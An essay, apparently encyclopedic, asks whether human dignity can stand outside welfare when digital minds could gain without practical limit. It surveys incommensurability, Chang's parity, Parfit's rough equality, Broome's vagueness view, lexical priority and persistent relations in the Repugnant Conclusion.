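# Can dignity stand outside welfare? Incommensurability, parity and lexical priority

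## Dignity, welfare and gains without an upper limit

Human dignity, in ethics and in human rights law, is the standing of a person that rules out treating them in certain ways, whatever others would gain. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. The two rarely conflict openly, because killing or enslaving someone is terrible for the victim and usually does others too little good to raise a doubt. But philosophers have long asked whether dignity still rules out such treatment when the good to others is very large. If dignity is one more good on the same scale as welfare, then some gain is large enough to justify killing, enslaving or dispossessing a person. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain how dignity stands outside the scale. Some philosophers hold that the two values have no common measure, some that dignity takes strict priority over welfare, and others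 that dignity is a status rather than a quantity.

The possibility of digital minds, computer systems with experiences or interests of their own, makes the question harder to ignore, because such minds might one day gain welfare without any practical upper limit.

### From the utility monster to the super-beneficiary

Robert Nozick gave the classic example of unlimited gains in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people ought to bring about the greatest total welfare. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice than the people making the sacrifice lose. Suppose a loaf of bread is worth ten units of welfare to a hungry person and a thousand to the monster. Total welfare is higher if the monster eats it. A person would have had enough after a loaf or two, but the monster never does, so utilitarianism seems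 to require people to give it the next loaf too, and eventually everything else they have, including their lives. Nozick thought this requirement unacceptable.

Reactions to the utility monster may depend on how well off it is at the start. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell imagined one that begins in massive suffering, and argued that intuitions may then reverse. This is a reason for care with any case in which one party loses and another gains, because intuitions favour relieving agony more strongly than benefiting someone who is already content.

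It is also unclear whether anyone can really conceive of such a being. Derek Parfit granted in 1984 that it is hard to picture one life containing millions of times the value of the happiest human life. But a population millions of times larger is easy to imagine, and it produces much the same result. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) started from this exchange and argued that technology could supply both kinds of gain. They considered "monster" pejorative and used *super-beneficiary* for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, as distinct from a "super-patient", whose moral status is superhuman. They listed nine paths to superhuman welfare, three of which are fairly concrete.

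The first is copying. Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and a copied mind is mature from the start, whereas a human baby takes many years to mature. If one digital mind and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than a billion after thirty days, given enough hardware. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later tentatively proposed, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that two runs of a program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. A reader who doubts this can suppose that the copies differ slightly.

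Speed, by contrast, can benefit a single mind that already exists. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people do. At a thousandfold speed, a mind would live through about two years and nine months in a day. If a good life is better when it lasts longer, and its length is measured in experienced time, then the mind would have a thousand years' worth of welfare in one calendar year. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, roughly in proportion to the speed at first and more steeply as the machines approach the limits of the technology.

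A digital mind may also have a lower cost of living, since it needs no food or housing and does not fall ill or grow old in the biological way. As an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, which makes a strong case for the digital minds whenever energy is scarce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary prepared for Arb Research, objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument and no source for the claim that digital subsistence would be cheaper.

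The same commentary also argues that copying a digital mind of ordinary efficiency, even a billion times, does not make any of the copies a super-beneficiary. This is true by definition, but it offers little comfort to someone worried about dignity, because the total gain threatens to outweigh the person, and that total grows whether each mind gains enormously or a great many gain a little.

The number of paths matters because a critic has to refute every one. If four independent paths each had an even chance of failing, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. Shulman and Bostrom call their conclusion more robust for this reason, and some of the paths, such as cost of living, matter on almost any theory of welfare. The paths are not fully independent, though, because they all presuppose that a digital mind can have welfare. Whether any present AI system does is unsettled. In *A warning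 about ‘model welfare’*, Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman (2026), flatly denies that AIs feel or suffer, and quotes a document in which Anthropic says it is unsure whether its model Claude has interests that matter morally.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was that digital minds could have the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. Most doubted that individual super-beneficiaries, with more than a thousand times a human's capacity, would add much to the total within ten years, so most of the capacity would have to come from the number of minds. A large capacity for welfare doesn't guarantee high welfare, and the respondents disagreed about whether these lives would be good on balance. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital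 minds likely or important. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, found that hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050 were real possibilities, but counted systems by visible traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, which do not establish that anything goes well or badly for them.

The gains are still finite, because matter and energy are finite and can support only a finite number of minds. But if defenders of dignity reply that the gains will never get that large, they make a person's protection depend on a forecast about computer hardware.

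### What human rights thought means by dignity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word "dignity" mostly referred to rank or elevation until about 1830–1850, and only later acquired a stable use for an unearned worth or status that all people share. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens with the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, which it describes as a foundation of freedom, justice and peace.

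The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four features that people commonly associate with dignity in international law. Dignity is *universal*, meaning that every human person has it, including war criminals. It is *inalienable* because it comes with being human, so nobody can sell it or sign it away. It is *unconditional*, meaning that a person doesn't have to do anything to acquire or keep it. It is also *overriding*, meaning that it has priority when it conflicts with other considerations. These features are not a strict definition, and some uses of the word in medicine or everyday speech lack one or more of them. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that an equivalent can replace whatever has a price, whereas what has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent.

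Calling a consideration "overriding", or saying that it "has priority", can mean two things. It can have priority because it matters a great deal, as the risk of a child's death has priority over the convenience of a shortcut, or it can have priority however much is at stake on the other side. In ordinary politics the two readings lead to nearly the same conclusions because the gains on offer are modest, but the conclusions differ when the gains keep growing. The philosopher Remy Debes, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, wants any account of dignity to make it "in some sense" incommensurable with other values, and a good deal depends on which sense is meant.

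### The test case

In a schematic case, one person suffers a grave violation of dignity, such as killing or enslavement, so that *n* digital minds each gain one unit of welfare, such as one good hour. The number *n* can be arbitrarily large. The minds already exist, the gains are certain, nobody else is affected, and the victim has not consented. Seizing a person's body or freedom also differs from leaving them with fewer resources, which can happen without anyone violating them.

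This trade raises three questions. Can some value of *n* make the world *better* with the trade than without it? Can some value of *n* make the trade *permitted*, so that an agent who makes it does no wrong? Can some value of *n* make the trade *required*, so that an agent who refuses it does wrong?

When only two options are available, a utilitarian holds that the agent must choose the better one. Most people distinguish between what is better, what is permitted and what is required. Giving a kidney to a stranger may well make the world better, and it is permitted, but few think it is required. A surgeon who kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others leaves more people alive, yet many who accept that this outcome is better still hold that the surgeon may not do it. Whatever is required is also permitted, but not vice versa. So a theory that forbids the trade at every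 *n* also implies that nobody is ever obliged to make it, while a theory that only removes the obligation may still permit it.

A theory can *block the trade* in three senses. It can imply that no value of *n* makes the trade better, that none makes it permitted, or that none makes it required. The difference matters a great deal, because a theory that blocks only the requirement lets the agent accept the trade as well as refuse it, which gives the victim little protection.

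### The assumptions that carry the trade

Why should a large enough *n* win at all? The answer takes a little vocabulary about rankings.

An *ordinal* ranking gives only the order of the options, like finishing places in a race. A *cardinal* ranking also gives the size of the gaps, like finishing times. Adding up gains requires cardinal information and, because the gains belong to different minds, a common scale. As Shulman and Bostrom note, the standard method of deriving a numerical scale from an agent's choices leaves the zero and the unit arbitrary for each agent, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees. Some further principle has to align these scales so that "one unit each" means the same for every mind, and the test case assumes that someone has found one.

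A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. If a town council can fund either a swimming pool or the restoration of a medieval fresco, it may be that neither option is better and they are not equally good, in which case the ranking is incomplete. A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "beats" in rock, paper, scissors is not. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock, so the game has no best move.

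The last assumption does most of the work. A ranking is *Archimedean* if enough of any positive good exceeds any given amount of another. Money is the familiar example: a fortune of any size is worth less than some pile of pennies. Dictionary order is a familiar exception. "Azzzz" comes before "b", and no number of further z's will move it past, because the first letter settles the matter before the others count. (Philosophers who rank dignity before welfare in this way speak of *lexical priority*.)

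Now put dignity and welfare on one additive scale. Let the violation count as a loss of *d* units, where *d* can be any finite number, and let each digital mind's gain count as one. The net value of the trade is

*n* − *d*,

which is positive as soon as *n* is greater than *d*. Someone who thinks a killing is as bad as the loss of a trillion good hours sets *d* at 10¹², and the trade becomes an improvement with one mind more than a trillion. A critic may reply that this undervalues a human being and multiply *d* by a thousand. The threshold then rises to a quadrillion, and the conclusion is otherwise the same. With the daily copying described earlier, it would take about ten more days to get there. Giving dignity a greater weight therefore postpones the trade and never blocks it.

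Anyone who uses this formula accepts completeness and transitivity, because it gives each outcome a single number. Of any two numbers, one is greater or they are equal, and "greater than" is transitive. The Archimedean assumption is separate, and a single scale can do without it if the gains do not simply add up. Suppose that the first mind's gain counts as one, the second's as a half, the third's as a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches two, so no number of minds outweighs a violation that counts as two or more. The odd drawback is that the fiftieth mind's hour counts for less than a trillionth as much as the first's, even though both minds enjoy their hours equally.

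The trade thus rests on several premises, and defenders of dignity disagree about which to reject. Those who say that dignity and welfare have no common measure reject completeness, and those who rank dignity strictly first reject the Archimedean assumption. Others believe in inviolability, the status of being someone whom others may not harm in certain ways for the sake of third parties. They need not dispute the ranking at all, because on their view the world with the trade might be better and it would still be wrong to bring it about by such means.

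## Four relations that are often confused

A person who calls dignity and welfare "incommensurable" may mean only that no unit measures both, or may be making the stronger claim that neither is better than the other. Some writers even use the word for the view that dignity always takes priority. These claims have different consequences for trading dignity against welfare, so it helps to define the terms first.

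Two things are *incommensurable*, in the sense used here, when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They are *incomparable* when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", describes how two things compare, whereas a negative one, such as "not better than", only rules out a way they might compare. Two things are *on a par* when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity, if there is such a relation, is therefore a second way of being incommensurable, alongside incomparability. *Lexical priority* is a ranking that compares options by one value first and uses a second value only to break ties, so an option that ranks higher on the first value is better overall.

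A simple test distinguishes most of these relations. It starts with two options, neither of which seems better, and improves one very slightly. The improved option is now better if the two were equally good, but it may not be if they were incommensurable. Under lexical priority, an option that does worse on the first value stays worse however much of the second is added. The test doesn't distinguish incomparability from parity, and philosophers disagree about whether anything can.

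### One word, several meanings

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of the diagonal of a unit square, which is √2, so the side and the diagonal had no common measure that they recognised. Chang (2013) surveys six later philosophical uses in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* and recommends staying close to this origin. She calls two values incommensurable if no cardinal unit measures both, and reserves "incomparable" for things that nobody can rank at all.

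Things that are incommensurable in Chang's sense may therefore still be comparable. As Chang observes in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, achieving a lifetime's goal does much more for a life than eating one gourmet meal, but it is hard to believe that it does exactly 6.4 times as much. Someone could agree that dignity and welfare are incommensurable in this sense and still hold that a trillion good hours outweigh a killing.

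Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which did much to start the modern debate, uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, for cases where neither thing is better and they are not equally good. Reiff's *Incommensurability and moral value* (2013) also rejects Chang's distinction and argues that values cannot be incommensurable yet comparable. James Griffin used "incommensurability" more broadly to include "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that trumping is compatible with measuring both values on a cardinal scale.

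The confusion matters because incomparability is symmetrical. If a killing is incomparable with a trillion good hours, the hours are equally incomparable with the killing, so there is no more reason to put dignity first than to put welfare first. Chang makes the same point about people who call friendship incomparable with money. They usually mean that friendship is the higher of the two, which is an emphatic comparison. A defender of dignity who wants it to rank above welfare, and not just to avoid ranking below it, needs something other than incomparability.

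### Better in what respect?

A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or weight. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, holds that comparisons of value have the same form. One thing is better than another with respect to something, which she calls the *covering consideration*. Even chalk and cheese are comparable with respect to taste, since cheese tastes better. The covering consideration may be a single value, such as beauty, or just a list of everything relevant to the choice. "Goodness as a career", for example, might cover salary, interest, colleagues and free time.

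Chang calls two items *noncomparable* when the covering consideration fails to apply to at least one of them. The number four and a dream are noncomparable in tastiness, because neither is the kind of thing that could have a taste. Two items are incomparable only if the consideration applies to both and the comparison still fails. Chang thinks noncomparability has little practical importance, since no real choice depends on whether a number tastes better than a dream.

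In the test case, the choice of covering consideration can by itself determine the answer. The trade is better with respect to total welfare once *n* exceeds the welfare the victim loses, but refusing is better at every *n* with respect to how people treat the victim. The disputed comparison is between the two outcomes as wholes, where both welfare and treatment are supposed to count. Some defenders of dignity will say that it is not the sort of thing that can contribute to the goodness of outcomes. Dignity and welfare would then be noncomparable with respect to the goodness of outcomes, but the two outcomes would not be, since an outcome can still be good or bad for other reasons.

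A claim of incomparability can also concern either abstract values or particular instances of them. Chang argues that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, an excellent instance of one is usually comparable with a poor instance of the other. Happiness and the pleasures of food and drink might be incomparable as contributions to a good life, but achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal clearly contributes more than a lukewarm cup of coffee. So even if dignity and welfare are incomparable in general, a particular killing may still be comparable with a particular number of good hours.

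### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Why believe that anything is incommensurable? The usual answer is the *small improvement argument*. Ronald de Sousa gave a version about preferences in 1974, and Raz made the version about value famous. Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
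2. A slightly improved legal career, with a somewhat higher salary and no other change, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.

It follows that the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, the improved legal career would be better than the musical career as well as the original legal one. That contradicts premise 3. By premise 1, neither original career is better or worse than the other, so none of the three familiar relations holds. The argument relies only on ordinary assumptions about "better" and "at least as good as", mainly transitivity, and even opponents of the conclusion accept that it is valid.

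The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first and third are easier to question because both are judgements about very different things, and people are often unsure how such things compare. Perhaps one career is better and nobody can tell which. Chang (2002) gives three replies to this objection in *The Possibility of Parity*.

She begins with a case in which ignorance is unlikely. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information, and she is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is difficult to see what hidden fact she could be missing. (The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that by the time one reaches the tea, the memory of the coffee is fading, and reported having had this trouble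 with whiskies. Chang suggests comparing two dresses, which one can see side by side.)

A sceptic may accept this for tastes but not for careers, policies or anything else of importance. Chang therefore describes a hiring committee that must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in print. The members read everything, argue at length, and conclude that neither has shown more. They have a good deal of evidence, and it supports their conclusion. Anyone who insists that one philosopher must be ahead, or that the two are exactly level, has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

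Her last reply does not depend on particular cases. She imagines a legal career in which only the salary varies. A high enough salary makes it better than the musical career, and a low enough one makes it worse. She then assumes that a single dollar can never turn a legal career that is worse than the musical one into one that is better. Somewhere between the extremes there must then be a salary at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar difference would then take it from worse to better, which contradicts her assumption, so the careers are not equally good either. This version is more general, but it depends heavily on the assumption about the dollar, which looks suspiciously like the claim that one hair never makes the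 difference between being bald and not being bald.

The same argument applies to the test case. Suppose that at some value of *n* the world with the trade is neither better nor worse than the world without it. Now suppose that one more mind in the world with the trade gains one more good hour, which certainly improves that world. If it still isn't better than the world without the trade, the two were not equally good. The argument doesn't show whether the relation would also survive a very large addition, such as a trillion good hours. That is the separate question of whether the relation is *persistent*.

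### Mozart, Michelangelo and a very bad sculptor

Raz took the small improvement argument to establish incomparability. That follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, an assumption Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis. Many philosophers regard it as true by definition. To cast doubt on it, Chang tells a story about two communities on opposite banks of a river. One community believes that "better" and "worse" are the only possibilities. When a fisherman from the other bank tells a visitor from this community that their two fish are equally good, the visitor is baffled, because he thinks that if neither fish is better or worse, they must be incomparable. He seems to have overlooked a relation, and Chang thinks that people who believe in only three relations may have overlooked a fourth.

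Her argument for a fourth relation uses Mozart and Michelangelo. She supposes that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a long series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Each sculptor is slightly worse than the last in one respect of creativity and otherwise the same. Mozart and Talentlessi are plainly comparable, because Mozart was more creative.

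Chang then adds that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. She calls this the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. If Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is also comparable with a slightly better sculptor, and with the next, and so on up to Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, they are on a par.

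Chang herself limits the principle to comparisons that balance one respect against another. Some comparisons follow a different kind of rule. Suppose that one person's well-being can't be weighed against another's, so we use what economists call a Pareto rule, on which one state of affairs is better than another if and only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Let the first number in each pair be your well-being and the second mine. The states (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, since each is better for one of us. But if your well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change in one respect has made the two states comparable, and reversing it would make them incomparable again.

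This limit is a problem for anyone who hopes to show that dignity and welfare are on a par. Many defenders of dignity deny that a person's standing is something to weigh against other people's gains. If they are right, the principle doesn't apply and the chaining argument can't begin. The argument may work if they are wrong, but only because dignity is then already being weighed against those gains.

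The argument also needs a suitable series of small changes, because enough changes of one kind can bring in a value of a different kind. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at which point the career also offers membership of the upper class. The career at the highest salary may then be comparable with a career in hang gliding for a reason that did not apply at the lowest. She thinks the series of sculptors avoids this problem, and one good series is enough to establish that parity is possible.

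A more basic objection is that the principle begs the question. Somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo there must be a last sculptor who is less creative than Mozart and a next one who is not. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, notes that a committed believer in the three relations will deny that this next sculptor is comparable with Mozart, since for such a person comparability ends where "worse than" ends. The objection has some force, because everyone has to admit that one small step can end "worse than". Insisting that the same step can't end comparability assumes that some other positive relation takes over, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Boot rejects the principle outright and sides with Raz.

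Another worry is that the chain is a sorites, the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so that a single grain counts as a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, examines whether Chang's argument is one. If "comparable" is vague, each step seems true only because the boundary between comparable and incomparable is blurred, and the conclusion may still be false. Chang accepts that her argument has the form of a sorites but points out that some arguments of that form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number reached in this way is natural.

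Chang's main reply concerns how people settle borderline cases. Suppose Jack has to sort Herbert, whose hair is thinning, as "bald" or "not bald". Jack knows everything about Herbert's hair and can see that the case is borderline, so he may as well toss a coin. If Jill sorts him the other way, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they have something to argue about, and a coin toss would not settle it. Chang concludes that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. A defender of vagueness can answer that borderline cases of "creative" or "good" are worth arguing about in a way that borderline cases of "bald" are not. Chang allows that such vagueness might exist, but says its defenders still have to explain it.

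Chang explains parity by sorting evaluative differences according to whether they have a size and whether they favour one side. When one thing is better, the difference has a size and favours that thing. When two things are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. On her account, parity is the remaining combination, a difference that has a size but favours neither side. She once compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles by air but has no direction. Carlson objects that distance belongs to a pair of cities, whereas goodness belongs to each thing separately. One city can be further north than another, but it can't be "more distant" on its own.

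Carlson defines parity using only the word "better". Suppose the lawyer's salary rises until the legal career only just fails to be better than the musical one. This improved career is better than the original legal career. When some third item stands in this position, or in the corresponding position on the lower side, the first two are on a par. The definition makes parity less mysterious, but Carlson does not claim that any two things are on a par. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers that give its value in each respect, and counts two items as on a par when each is ahead in some respects. Taken alone, this condition seems too broad. Talentlessi was presumably a better sculptor than Mozart, but that does not put them on a par.

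### Other explanations of hard cases

Griffin and Derek Parfit thought that some things are *roughly equal*. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is a little better than the First. It need not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist, because comparisons between poets and novelists are imprecise. Parfit thought this imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts. He did not mean that the words are vague, that the two candidates are close in value, or that the choice between them is unimportant.

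Rough equality and parity give the same result in the small improvement test, and their difference is mainly theoretical. As Chang reads him, Parfit kept the three familiar relations and allowed each to be precise or imprecise, whereas parity is a separate relation. She argues that he should have accepted parity, because if two things were equal in any real sense, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other, and this does not happen with imprecise equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Parfit's notion too elusive to say with confidence how it differs from hers.

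John Broome, by contrast, thinks that vagueness explains the hard cases and that nothing is incommensurable. On his view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a balding man is bald. His argument depends on what he calls the *collapsing principle*: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Broome compares this to a pair of scales, where the slightest tilt shows which object is heavier.

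In rough outline, Broome imagines a series of legal careers that ranges from much worse than the musical career to much better, and supposes that the careers in the middle are incommensurable with it. The upper edge of this middle zone is surely vague, so for some legal career, it is false that the musical career is better but unclear whether the legal career is better. The collapsing principle then implies that the legal career is better, so the case is not unclear. The same reasoning removes every unclear case at the edge. Broome concludes that a zone of incommensurability would need sharp edges, and since "better" is obviously vague, he thinks there is no such zone.

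The principle has attracted many counterexamples. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, describe a bronze statue to which a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. It is definitely false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. So by the principle the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. Chang objects instead that the picture of the scales is persuasive only for properties that come in units, such as weight, and that most values don't.

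The vagueness view can be defended without Broome's argument. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so there may be no need to posit incommensurability as well. But vagueness gives little support to the claim that dignity stands outside welfare. If a large enough *n* makes the trade better, vagueness only leaves the answer unclear for some values of *n*, and at larger values the trade is still clearly better.

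Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome's conclusion and argue for it from language. The inference from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" seems valid, and it still seems valid if "good" is replaced with "beautiful", "interesting" or an invented adjective. But if two papers were incomparable or on a par, the first sentence would be true of them and the second false. The simplest explanation, they argue, is that of any two things to which a comparative applies, at least one is at least as good, as beautiful or as interesting as the other. They exclude noncomparable things, such as a number and a song compared for hairiness. They treat the lawyer and the clarinettist as a borderline case.

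Dorr and colleagues reject the possible objection that people take for granted that the papers are comparable. If comparisons always carried that assumption, the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" should sound odd when nobody knows whether the papers are comparable, and it doesn't. They also reject the suggestion that the inference merely works in most cases. Most food is not pecan pie, yet nobody is tempted to think that "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is valid.

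These are good points about how people talk, but everyday talk about student papers may not settle what is true of a killing and a trillion good hours. Another set of their arguments starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. If that principle is right, two things cannot be incomparable when one is good and the other is not. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to these arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*.

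Even if all options are comparable, trading dignity for welfare is not automatically justified. Dictionary order, for example, is complete but not Archimedean. It ranks every pair of options, but no gain in the lower-priority value, however large, can outweigh a loss in the higher-priority one. Universal comparability would rule out incommensurability as a defence of dignity, but not lexical priority.

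Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value relations through preferences. One thing is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two things are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. This explains the example of the two careers, where everyone ought to prefer the better-paid legal career to the original one, but a reasonable person may still prefer music to both. Two things are incomparable if the only permissible attitude is to neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

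A person can have four attitudes to any pair: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, or having no attitude. Each may or may not be permissible, but at least one must be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz accepts that some of these relations may never occur. He defines imprecise equality in the same way as parity, so on his account the dispute between Chang and Parfit disappears.

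Johan Gustafsson has objected that if Chang's argument works for value, a similar argument should establish a fourth kind of preference. Dorr and colleagues object to Rabinowicz's account. Suppose the only permissible attitudes are preferring X to Y and being indifferent between them. On Rabinowicz's account, X is then at least as good as Y, and Y is not at least as good as X, but X is not better than Y. This violates what looks like a basic rule for the word "better", though Rabinowicz seems willing to accept the result.

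If a killing and the resulting gains are on a par in his sense, a person may reasonably prefer that the trade not happen, but may just as reasonably prefer that it happen.

### The relations side by side

In the table below, "usually not" means that a small improvement can occasionally make one option better than the other, as it did when (9, 10) became (10, 10). The table includes equality and rough equality for comparison.

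| Relation | What holds between the two sides | Does a small improvement to one side change the verdict? | Is either side better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | They have exactly the same value | Yes, the improved side becomes better | No |
| Incommensurable | Neither is better and they are not equally good | Usually not | No |
| Incomparable | No positive value relation of any kind | Usually not | No |
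| On a par | A fourth positive relation, so they are comparable | Usually not | No |
| Roughly equal | An imprecise kind of equality, so they are comparable | Usually not | No |
| Lexical priority of dignity over welfare | Dignity decides, and welfare only breaks ties | No gain in welfare does if the sides differ in dignity; if they tie on dignity, any gain does | Yes, the side that does better on dignity |

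## Parity and rough equality against ever larger gains

Two options that are on a par usually stay on a par after a small improvement to one of them. But the gains in the test case can be large, because *n* can keep rising. Parity protects the victim only if it still holds at very large values of *n*, and in most cases it doesn't. Blocking the trade here means ensuring that no value of *n* makes it *better* than sparing the person. What an agent may do when neither option is better is a separate question.

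### A band of reasonable weights

Suppose reasonable people disagree about how much welfare would outweigh a person's protection from being killed. Every figure from a thousand to a billion units is reasonable, and no others are. Anyone who accepts a given figure prefers the trade once the welfare gain, *n*, exceeds it. In Rabinowicz's terms, the options are on a par as long as people may reasonably prefer either.

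With fewer than a thousand minds, every reasonable weighting favours sparing the person, so the trade is worse. With a million minds, someone who sets the figure at ten thousand prefers the trade and someone who sets it at a hundred million opposes it. Neither is mistaken, so the options are on a par, and would remain so if another hundred thousand minds gained an hour each. With more than a billion minds, even the most protective weighting favours the trade, so it is better.

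Parity would last about twenty days with the daily copying described earlier. A defender of dignity could raise the top of the band to a quadrillion, which would add another twenty days. But this only postpones the trade, just as a greater weight did on a single scale.

The result doesn't depend on Rabinowicz's account. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, also expects a large enough improvement to end parity in ordinary cases. Two careers may be on a par, but one becomes better if its salary rises far enough. She adds that most believers in incomparability would say something similar. A mediocre physicist and a mediocre musician may be incomparable in creativity, but a physicist who improves to Einstein's level is clearly more creative than the musician.

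A large enough improvement also ends rough equality. A slightly better poet need not deserve the prize more than the novelist, but a poet of Shakespeare's rank would deserve it more than a middling novelist. Chang argues that if imprecise equality is a form of equality, a large enough improvement to one item should make it better than the other. Believers in rough equality may object that the band of rough equality can't have exact edges at a thousand and a billion. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, expected a zone of imprecise equality to have further zones around it, in which it is indeterminate whether one thing is better or the two are imprecisely equal. A large enough *n* still lies beyond these zones.

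On the vagueness view, which Elson defends in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, the figures from a thousand to a billion are different acceptable ways of making the word "better" precise. The three views disagree about the middle of the band and agree about what lies above it:

| Number of minds that gain | Parity | Rough equality | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a thousand | The trade is worse | The trade is worse | The trade is clearly worse |
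| Between a thousand and a billion | The options are on a par | The options are roughly equal | It is unclear whether the trade is better |
| More than a billion | The trade is better | The trade is better | The trade is clearly better |

### Persistence and the Repugnant Conclusion

The exception is a *persistent* relation between two options, which is one that survives any increase in the quantity on one side. If sparing the person and making the trade were persistently on a par, no value of *n* would make the trade better. Philosophers introduced persistence in a reply to an argument about the value of populations.

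Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. His *Continuum Argument* for it moves in small steps from a world, A, in which many people have excellent lives. A second world has many more people, whose lives are only slightly less good, and it seems better than A. A third seems better than the second for the same reason, and so on down to a world, Z, with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before, Z is better than A, because "better than" is transitive.

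Parfit replied that the larger worlds need not be better than their neighbours, and may be only imprecisely equal to them. Unlike precise equality, this relation isn't transitive. A life as a fairly successful writer may be no worse than a life as a doctor, which may be no worse than a life as a slightly more successful writer. The first life is still worse than the third. Similarly, Z can be worse than A even if no world in the series is worse than the one before it. Parfit admitted that it can seem odd to deny that a slight loss of quality is worth a huge gain in numbers, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe. (Others diagnose the argument differently. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, thinks that vagueness is often the most natural explanation, and Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that some arguments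 of this kind are invalid.)

Chang sets out a short proof, due to Toby Handfield, that a single step of imprecise equality isn't enough and there must be at least two. Suppose that A is better than Z, and that every world is better than the one before it except Q, which is on a par with its predecessor P. Then P is at least as good as A, A is better than Z, and Z is at least as good as Q. By transitivity, P is better than Q, which contradicts the assumption that they are on a par.

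Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, pointed out that the steps must also be persistent. Suppose that a thousand people with excellent lives are on a par with two thousand people whose lives are slightly less excellent. If a million people with those slightly less excellent lives would be better than the original thousand, a defender of the Continuum Argument can put a million people into the second world and carry on. The reply works only if no number of people with those lives would be better than the original thousand. Similarly, if the step is vague, it must remain vague however large the second population becomes.

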